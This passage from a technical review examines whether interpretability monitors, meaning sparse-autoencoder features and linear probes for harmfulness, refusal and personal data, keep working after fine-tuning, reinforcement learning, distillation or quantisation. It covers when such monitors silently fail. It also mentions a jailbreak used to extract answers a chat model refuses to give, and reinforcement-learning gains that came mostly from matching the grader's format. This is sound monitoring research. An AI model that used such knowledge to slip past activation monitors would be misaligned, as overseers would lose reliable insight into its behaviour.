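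Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, also applied a base model's SAE to the last layer of a chat model. It explained only 0.50 of the variance in the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. Chat training may not be the only cause, because the activations come from the deepest layer and only from the last token of the prompt. Running the same SAE on the base model at the same position would provide the natural baseline.

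Individual features can still be useful when the overall fit is poor. One feature in that SAE was active on all of the chat model's refusals, though also on 49% of its wrong answers. Kazei added the feature's direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. When enough of it was added, the most likely first word of all 30 replies became a typical refusal opening such as "As". The feature's effect on the first word is therefore well established, but its name is less certain because the SAE's reconstruction is so incomplete.

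Researchers also define explained variance in different ways. Suppose a model's activations are (10, 1) half the time and (10, −1) the other half, and an SAE always outputs their average, (10, 0). The SAE captures none of the variation, and its squared error is 1. *Gemma Scope* measures variance from the average activation, so the SAE's explained variance is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Wang and colleagues measure it from a vector of zeros, which gives 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. An SAE can therefore score high on the second measure even if it loses every concept.

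### Reinforcement learning and a shared dictionary

An SAE trained only on the base model has no features for concepts that appear later. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, train one SAE per layer on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints together. They then freeze it and run it on each checkpoint. Every feature has the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its average strength:

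drift = average strength at the last checkpoint − average strength at the start

Du and colleagues applied this to 13 checkpoints from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve maths problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Because drift is an average, a value of 0.060 could come from a feature that gains 0.06 in strength on every prompt, or from one that becomes active at a strength of 3 on another 2% of prompts. Du and colleagues therefore also track the share of examples on which each feature is active.

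The features that grew stronger were mostly active on arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical formulas and breaks between reasoning steps. Those that weakened included features for the objects and units in a problem. The feature names are somewhat uncertain because they are based on tokens in the model's replies, whereas the SAE was trained on data from the last token of each prompt.

This pattern suggests that the model mainly learned to format its answers differently. To test this, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. They graded the answers both strictly, requiring the format rewarded in training, and leniently, ignoring the format.

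| Model | Correct under strict grading | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with the directions added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

About 86% of the total increase in feature strength happened in the first 50 training steps. Accuracy changed much less under lenient grading than under strict grading, so most of the early gain in accuracy came from giving answers in a form the grader could read. Real improvement was slower, with lenient accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% over a further 2,000 steps.

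The researchers also found a set of features for arithmetic reasoning, whose effect was harder to reproduce. Removing them substantially lowered accuracy, but adding their directions to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. These features may depend on computation that continues throughout the reply, which adding a fixed direction can't supply.

The fixed dictionary makes checkpoints easy to compare, but it can't distinguish a change in a feature's direction from the model using that feature less strongly. An old dictionary applied to a new version of the model has the same limitation. The SAE may also fail to learn a concept that appears only at the last checkpoint, because that concept makes up a small part of the pooled training data. Du and colleagues similarly argue that SAE-Track is poorly suited to detecting new features because it inherits its dictionary from the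 previous checkpoint.

### How far a concept's average moves

*Capsule Lens* finds a named concept's axis without a learned dictionary. It rescales the activations from examples of the concept to length one and averages them. It also records the span, which is the largest cosine distance between any example and the axis, and the range of the activations' original lengths. Comparing these measurements between checkpoints can show whether the concept has turned, spread out or changed in magnitude.

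The earlier PPO result, in which axes turned by 11 to 15 degrees, comes from Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA and tracked visual concepts at five layers. Almost all the turning happened in the last layer, where the average cosine distance reached about 0.026, or 13 degrees. The range of lengths in that layer shrank within the first 50 steps and held steady while the axes kept turning.

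This movement may come from a shift shared by all activations rather than from changes to individual concepts. Each concept's axis is the average activation over examples of that concept. No average over other examples is subtracted, so the axis includes whatever all the activations share. Suppose the average activation is (10, 1) for pictures of dogs and (10, −1) for pictures of cars. If training adds (0, 2) to every activation, the averages become (10, 3) and (10, 1), and both axes turn by about 11 degrees. But the difference between dogs and cars is still (0, 2). A probe along that direction would separate them as well as before, although its threshold would need to change.

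One test suggests that something like this could have happened in Qwen2-VL. The researchers took each concept's region, defined by its axis, span and range of lengths, and tested it on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept. In the part of the model that processes language, only 50.7% of the pictures inside a region had the concept, compared with 50% by chance. The regions therefore describe pictures in general almost as well as they describe any one concept.

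The method worked better for words. For about 1,000 concepts defined by particular words, the corresponding figure in Qwen2.5-1.5B was 78.6%, and for 18 concepts from maths problems it was 60.7%. The researchers tracked those 18 concepts while training the model with GRPO for 750 steps, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 51.2% to 53.6%. Most concepts hardly changed at any layer. The clearest exception was "minute" at layer 27, whose span fell from 0.711 to 0.594 while its axis stayed fairly stable. This means the angle between the axis and the furthest example fell from 73 to 66 degrees. A single unusual example can determine the span, so this is weaker evidence of a change than a shift in the whole distribution would be.

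Pretraining gave very different results. When the researchers trained CLIP from scratch, the axes turned at every layer they tracked. The span in the last layer shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28, while the span in the earlier layers grew. They measured these changes from the tenth pass through the data because a network with random weights has no meaningful axes to compare.

### Comparing different kinds of drift

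A cosine distance of 0.026, a drift of 0.060 and an explained variance of 0.50 measure different things. To illustrate how they relate, the table uses an example feature that is active on 25% of inputs, always at a strength of 2. It shows how five possible outcomes of training would appear to someone who still has the old direction, assuming no other feature interferes.

| What happens to the feature | Cosine distance from the old direction | Average strength along the old direction | Share of inputs on which the old feature is active | Squared length that the old direction can't rebuild |
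|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| it turns 13 degrees | 0.026 | 0.49 | 25% | 5% |
| it turns 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| it is active on twice as many inputs | 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0% |
| it is active on equally many inputs, all different | 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0% |

All four measures miss the last change, though it would be the worst for a monitor. Finding it requires comparing the inputs that activate the feature, as Xu and colleagues do by reading each feature's strongest examples. Many such changes could have occurred in chat models despite the good reconstructions reported for them.

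Even two angles may not be comparable. Tsatsos found that the direction between safe and unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees during distillation and chat training. Any shift common to both groups of prompts cancels out of that measurement. The 13 degrees that *Capsule Lens* reports for reinforcement learning includes such shifts, so these figures don't establish that reinforcement learning moves concepts about half as far as distillation does.

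Comparisons within one study are safer, and several show more change in the later layers. The base SAE for Dream-7B failed only at the deepest layer, Du and colleagues measured more than four times as much drift at layer 27 as at layer 6, and PPO rotated the concept axes almost exclusively in the last layer. The agreement is more convincing because these results come from different measures. But the two reinforcement learning studies share three researchers and used small models from the same family. The last layers are also closest to the output, so a change in answer format would naturally appear there first.

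A monitor that reads a middle layer should therefore be more likely to keep working after an update than one that reads the last layer, at least when the update involves training of this kind. It could still fail even if average drift is small, and LoRA fine-tuning often weakened Duan's probes even though they were not confined to the last layer.

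## How much apparent change is noise?

Some of the change researchers measure between two versions of a model would appear even if the update had done nothing. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations learn different dictionaries, and two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe produce different models. To show that a feature drifted, researchers need to compare the measured change with the differences between repeated SAE training runs and between repeated fine-tuning runs.

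### Same activations, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired the features of two such SAEs using the double Hungarian matching described earlier, on encoders and decoders, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 as the threshold for a shared feature. Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M.

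So someone who trained one dictionary before an update and another after it could find that 70% of the old features had no counterpart, even if the model had not changed. The threshold is also lenient, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Tsatsos found that the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had turned by less than that, 17 to 35 degrees. Separately trained dictionaries are therefore a poor tool for measuring a modest rotation.

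Training SAEs with more seeds reduces the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features have a clear meaning, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The feature it was matched to in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words.

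### Unstable features, recurring subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they computed

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a feature at a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than the 30% for Llama partly because the rule ignores the encoders and the dictionary is much smaller.

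Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

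Yet the unstable features were not simply noise. Their directions occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable features, and the main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable directions in other runs. The SAEs seem to find the same region of activation space and divide it differently. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
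|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Run B | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

Each run has three perpendicular directions, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one run has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so under the matching rule all three features of run A count as vanished.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace can therefore produce instability, though, as the researchers acknowledge, the test doesn't show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way. Longer training doesn't solve the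 problem, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Can dictionaries be made to agree?

The share of unstable features depends on the sparsity method. In the GPT-2 experiments, only 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with the L1 penalty, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each token. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more stable. Another group has reported the opposite, and differences in how many features never activate may explain part of the conflict.

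Another remedy constrains the encoder. Suppose a single feature with encoder weights e and direction d rebuilds an activation x perfectly, so that x = (e·x)d. Then x is a multiple of d, which is possible only if e·d = 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, enforce this for every feature. They train a free vector a and compute the encoder from it:

e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

For example, if d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5). The constraint removes some of the freedom that allows training runs with different seeds to reach different solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs were more consistent across seeds throughout training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction in most comparisons and nearly eliminated features that never activate. The tests covered only Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

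Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

Some apparent stability between training runs comes from starting them at the same point. Archetypal SAEs (2025) keep each direction close to a weighted average of cluster centres in the data. Their dictionaries agreed well between runs, but the runs all began with the same decoder directions. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) gave ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M a shared start too. The average cosine distance between two runs was 0.112, lower than the 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and the 0.200 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. In a longer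 experiment, where both kinds started from different random directions, the archetypal runs were still 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens and the ordinary ones 0.17. These experiments are small, covering one layer of one language model and one class of pictures, but they are enough to undercut the claim that the archetypal constraint itself makes dictionaries more stable.

The same problem can affect comparisons between versions. SAE-Track starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one, so some of the agreement it finds may be inherited. Researchers can separate agreement that training produces from agreement that was there at the start by plotting the distance between runs from the first step onward. A distance that falls from a high value is evidence of convergence, but a distance that is zero throughout is not.

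### One dominant direction

The features ranked most important may be the most misleading. Many language models produce massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, so the first principal component can account for almost all the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

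An example shows why. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is (12, 0, 0). An SAE can rebuild it in several ways:

| Feature directions | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 10 and 10 | 20 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | 20 |

TopK training doesn't favour any of these as long as the SAE has active features to spare, so different seeds produce different ones. The cosine between a feature in the second row and one in the third is only 0.36. Removing one feature from the second row leaves (6, 8, 0) or (6, −8, 0), which adds a large false signal to the second coordinate. The removed feature then looks important mainly because it was cancelling part of its partner. An L1 penalty favours the first row, and adding a small one to Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%.

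This result can be reconciled with the finding, also from GPT-2, that stable features matter more. The features that divide up the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated, so random samples of stable and unstable features would mostly miss the reversal among the most important features.

The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction scores. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

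unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

When w = 0.97, an SAE that leaves 0.5% of the total variance unexplained misses about 17% of the remaining 3%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the rest. An old dictionary could therefore appear to fit a new version of the model very well while failing on most of its concepts. This problem largely doesn't affect the Gemma Scope results described earlier, because the two error measures nearly agree for those SAEs.

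Subtracting the dominant component before training the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction, raised sharing among the top 50 features in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, sharing rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. Dropping from the ranking any features that partly align with the dominant direction works almost as well and needs no retraining. But neither fix makes the whole dictionary reproducible, since overall sharing stayed between 44% and 68%.

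### The model's own units, or one useful decomposition?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is better seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", one of several. Some researchers hope instead that SAE features are the units a model really computes with, and that a good enough SAE would list them all. On Paulo and Belrose's view, SAEs trained with different seeds should be expected to learn different features, and they found that larger dictionaries agreed less.

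Some evidence also supports the more hopeful reading. About half the GPT-2 features recurred in nearly every run. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence must therefore depend on something the model learned. But recurrence doesn't prove that a feature is one of the model's own units, because every run has the same sparsity pressure and could reproduce the same artefact, such as absorption.

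Each of the two readings may be right about part of the dictionary. It makes sense to ask whether a feature is still present after an update if nearly every seed recovers it, but if few seeds do, it is better to ask whether the subspace around it is still present.

### Running the same fine-tuning again

Fine-tuning is a second source of noise, even with a perfectly reproducible dictionary, because its results vary from run to run. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this variation by repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds. They then checked whether the runs were further from the base model than from each other. The rerun band is the range of distances between the runs.

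They kept the measuring tool fixed by applying the same two SAEs, trained on the base model, to every version of Qwen3-1.7B:

1. Run 500 general texts through a version and record the feature strengths at layers 14 and 22 on the last token.
2. For each pair of features, one from each layer, average the product of their strengths over the texts, counting only the 2,000 largest products on each text.
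3. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages.

The distance between two versions is 1 minus the intersection over union of their lists. Replacing 300 of the 10,000 pairs gives 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058.

The main test used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example replies. The 900 examples were calls to software functions. Reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and each was 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, so two reruns differed by more than half as much as either differed from the base. Chen and colleagues also tested DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned earlier.

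| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

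SFT clearly moved the model outside its noise band, the range of variation between reruns. DPO was at the edge of its band, and training for five times as many steps hardly moved the model further. GRPO's change was within the variation between its reruns, even though GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks by about 36 percentage points. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which widened the band and made a change harder to detect.

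A real change can still produce a result inside the band. With ordinary distances, suppose every run moves 2 units in a shared direction and 3 units in its own direction, with all these directions perpendicular. Any two runs are then √(9 + 9) = 4.2 apart, but each is only √(9 + 4) = 3.6 from the base. The base stays inside the band unless the shared move exceeds 3 units. This geometry may not hold exactly for lists of feature pairs, but Chen and colleagues give the same warning and treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change.

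### What k reruns can establish

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the model no more than rerunning it does, so the base behaves like one more run. There are then k + 1 interchangeable models. At most one of them can be the odd one out, further from every other model than any of the others are from each other. If A and C both were, then for any third model G, A would have to be further from G than C is, and C further from G than A is. The chance that the base is the odd one out is therefore at most

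p = 1 / (k + 1)

With k = 4, the p-value can't be lower than 1/5, however large the distance. The four runs give six distances between reruns, but these aren't independent because each run appears in three of them. The SFT result lies 17.8 standard deviations from the average distance between reruns. This describes the size of the effect and can't be converted into a smaller p-value.

Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns for SFT, and the base lay outside the band for all 20, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. This bound assumes that the base could be just another run, but every run starts from it.

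Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four seeded SFT runs were further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of a complete split in either direction would be at most 2/70, or about 0.029. But the SFT runs also used different training data and a learning rate ten times higher, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

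Public models rarely come with the repeated training runs needed to measure this noise. Tulu 3, an open series built on Llama-3.1-8B, has a separate checkpoint for each stage of training but no reruns of the SFT or DPO stage. A large difference between two public checkpoints may well be real, but without reruns we can't tell how much of it would appear again if the training were repeated.

### Controls that removed false findings

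The simplest control is to make the same measurement on the matched base model. After GRPO, the top 1% of active features at layer 22 received 42.9% of the total weight of the retained pairs, far more than the 33% expected by chance. The figure for the base model was 42.7%, so this concentration is not a signature of reinforcement learning.

Dictionary width also helped produce a false pattern in which the weight received by the top 1% of features seemed to rise steeply with model size. Part of the rise came from comparing figures for different models and definitions. The rest came from counting 1% of the whole dictionary, which meant 655 features instead of 328 for the larger Qwen model. A measure that doesn't depend on width was nearly the same for both models (0.728 and 0.719).

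To test whether the SFT result depended on learned features, Chen and colleagues replaced the SAE encoders with random directions, though they tried only one random dictionary. SFT stood out from the GRPO band just as clearly, at 16.4 standard deviations compared with 15.9 with the SAE encoders. The change in the activations is therefore real, but detecting it is not evidence that the SAE's features are meaningful.

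Running identical weights on different types of graphics processor gave lists 0.030 to 0.037 apart, about as far apart as lists from two training runs. In an early analysis that mixed processor types, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 with more steps, which looked like a dose effect. On a single type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim. Shire and Kim had found that changing the processor barely affected a probe's false-positive rate, so the sensitivity probably comes from the cut-off at 10,000 pairs, where tiny differences can change which pairs make the list.

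A difference that passes all these controls still doesn't show that the model computes differently. When Chen and colleagues disrupted the features that distinguished the SFT model's list, the model's output changed far more than when they disrupted random features. But if fine-tuning had created a new mechanism, those features should have been more important in the SFT model than in the base model, and they were not.

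### What to report beside a claim of drift

For an SAE feature, the most useful number is its reappearance rate on the unchanged model. A feature with a rate of 0.6 will be missing from one new dictionary 40% of the time even if nothing has changed, and from three independent ones 6% of the time. For a feature with a rate of 0.95, the chance of being missing from even one is only 5%. The report should also give:

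- the matching rule and its threshold, and whether the dictionaries had the same starting weights or saw the data in the same order;
- the reconstruction error on each version, with and without the dominant direction;
- for a feature that seems lost, whether its direction still lies in the subspace of a few related new features;
- the same statistic on the base model, measured on the same type of processor;
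- the distance from the base next to the distances between reruns, and the number of reruns.

A probe avoids the first kind of noise almost entirely. Logistic regression with a penalty on the length of w has a single best solution, so the seed makes no difference if training converges. The choice of labelled examples still matters, and the split-half comparison described earlier can measure its effect. But a probe doesn't remove variation between training runs of the model itself. If only one fine-tuned model exists, we can claim that it differs from its base, but not that the training recipe moves the concept.

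## Does a probe trained on the old version still work on the new one?

A frozen probe often keeps working after a model update, but it fails often enough to need checking. Two 2026 studies measured this directly, and their results seem to conflict. Duan found that light fine-tuning frequently makes probes much less accurate, while Tsatsos found almost no loss even after distillation on 800,000 samples.

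### 2,520 tests on two chat models

Duan started from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B and trained probes for four properties of a prompt:

- whether it is harmful, using labels from the public dataset WildGuardMix;
- whether it contains personal data;
- whether it describes a high-stakes situation, using artificial prompts built from matched templates;
- whether a model should refuse it, using the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest.

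The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt at six layers. For each model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training examples. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. One probe tested on one updated model is a cell, and 2,520 cells were complete. Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70. Every probe had an AUC of 0.75 or higher before the updates.

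| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantisation of the weights (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

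QLoRA trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantised model. Merging adds the correction permanently to the original weights instead of computing it separately. Almost exactly the same cells had big drops with and without merging, so the damage comes from the correction, not from how the model runs it. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning also holds when the cut-off for a big drop is anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of cells had big drops under quantisation as a whole, compared with more than 35% under every kind of LoRA.

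The percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests. The 720 LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuned models, because Duan trained three corrections for each of the two chat models: one on general instructions, one on safety and one on removing personal data. In a separate check, three safety corrections that differed only in their random seed gave similar losses, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the result. QLoRA's higher rate may be partly due to its training data, since its cells all come from safety training while the LoRA cells average over all three kinds of data.

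The property made as much difference as the update:

| Property | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models, where only 16 of 840 cells had a big drop. For fine-tuned models alone, the counts imply a rate of at least 82% for personal data and at most 12% for refusal.

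Part of the difference comes from the probes' starting scores. By the rotation formula given earlier, a 30-degree turn lowers a score of 0.993 by about 0.01 and a score of 0.848 by about 0.035. But if rotation alone caused the median losses, the turn would have to be about 24 degrees for refusal and 47 degrees for personal data, so the personal-data probes also seem to have been more affected by the model change.

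Duan suggests that personal data may occupy directions along which activations vary little, which fine-tuning could displace more easily, but nobody has tested this. Duan also points out that some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal data. This can't be the main cause, because in a later experiment the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, including safety training. Safety training hardly affected the refusal probes, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

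The damage from LoRA appeared at most depths, and QLoRA did the most harm in the middle layers. For this kind of fine-tuning, a middle layer may therefore not be a safer place to read than the last one, although the drift studies in the previous sections suggested it would be.

### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the base. He grouped each type of safe XSTest prompt with the unsafe prompts that share its alarming words, then trained on seven of the eight groups and tested on the remaining one. The table gives averages over all eight test groups. The angle is how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned between the base model and its successor.

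| Base model | AUC on the base | Change, distilled | Angle | Change, chat | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The averages are close to zero but uncertain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, which is nearly a big drop by Duan's definition. A correct interval would be wider, because any two of the eight training sets share most of their prompts. The agreement across four model families is better evidence than any single row.

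A second test used prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring whether models refuse too much. The test has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that OR-Bench's moderation process judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The AUC on this test changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The angle by which the safety direction turned was a poor guide to how much separation between safe and unsafe prompts the frozen probes lost. To see whether that direction had turned unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 others from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation turned most of them by similar amounts. In the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation formula predicts. Some of the turn may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos treats this result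 as exploratory because it rests on four values and the chat models didn't show it consistently.

An old probe can keep the same AUC on a new model and still do worse than a probe trained on that model. In all eight successors, a probe trained on the successor had an AUC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the old probe had on the base model. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, the old probe reached 0.926 and a new one 0.951.

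### Harm, or words that sound harmful?

A probe could still work after an update merely because the new model still represents the same alarming words. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, its AUC was 0.640, while the probes' ranged from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.840 for the largest Qwen model.

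A monitor that uses a text classifier doesn't read the model's activations, so no update to the model can break it. It is hard to justify checking and repairing a probe after every release for a margin of 0.03.

With the default threshold of zero, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. The AUC barely changed, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the extra false alarms.

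A threshold also failed to carry over from one dataset to another, even when the model hadn't changed. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Answers that a chat model refuses to give

A probe can also predict what a model would answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used such probes to test whether chat training removes information or only stops the model from giving it. They asked the base versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B for numbers that the chat versions tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. The numbers need not be true, because the probe is only meant to predict what the model would say.

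They ran a neutral sentence about each occupation, country or person through the base model and trained a linear regression to predict the model's answer from the last token's activation. They then applied the regression, unchanged, to the chat model. They also used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, to get the chat model to answer, and correlated those answers with the regression's predictions.

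For many questions about occupations and countries, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, but probes trained on the chat model frequently did badly there too, so there may have been little to transfer. A failure could also mean that the chat model's answer had changed, even if its representation had not. The correlations are somewhat inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the layer that did best on the evaluation data. The successes still show that at least some of the information the chat model refuses to give stays where it was in the base model.

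### How far do the results conflict?

Duan's and Tsatsos's results conflict less than you would think from the headline numbers. Duan's refusal probes, which use the same XSTest prompts and labels as Tsatsos's harm probes, were the most stable of the four, with a median loss of 0.005. Most of Duan's big drops were on properties or datasets that Tsatsos didn't test.

Probes can still degrade on XSTest, though. Shire and Kim point to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, where ordinary probes on XSTest lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 AUC points after LoRA training on a few hundred refusals. Something besides the prompts must matter, but the two 2026 studies differ in four other ways, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

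| Difference | Duan | Tsatsos | Status as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | last token | average of the last eight | tested, but for other concepts |
| Layer | six fixed layers | best layer on the training prompts | partly tested |
| Prompt format | chat template | raw text | partly tested |
| Update | quantisation and LoRA on chat models | distillation and chat training on base models | mostly conjecture |

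The best direct evidence is for **token position**. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes between six base models and their chat or reasoning versions, mainly to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. He measured how much the probes lost in d′, the distance between the two classes in units of their spread (D in the earlier rotation formula). The average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth on the tokens of the text itself, but 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For a probe that starts at a d′ of 2.5, a loss of 0.15 lowers the AUC from 0.96 to 0.95, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 0.86.

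This fits the disagreement well, since Duan read the last token and Tsatsos mostly read the words of the prompt. But many of Laubrock's probes on the text were already at their maximum, so a small loss wouldn't have shown, and he didn't test harmfulness. Position also can't explain everything. In a small check, Duan's probes lost 0.082 when they read the model's reply and 0.030 when they read the prompt, so probes also get worse at positions other than the last prompt token.

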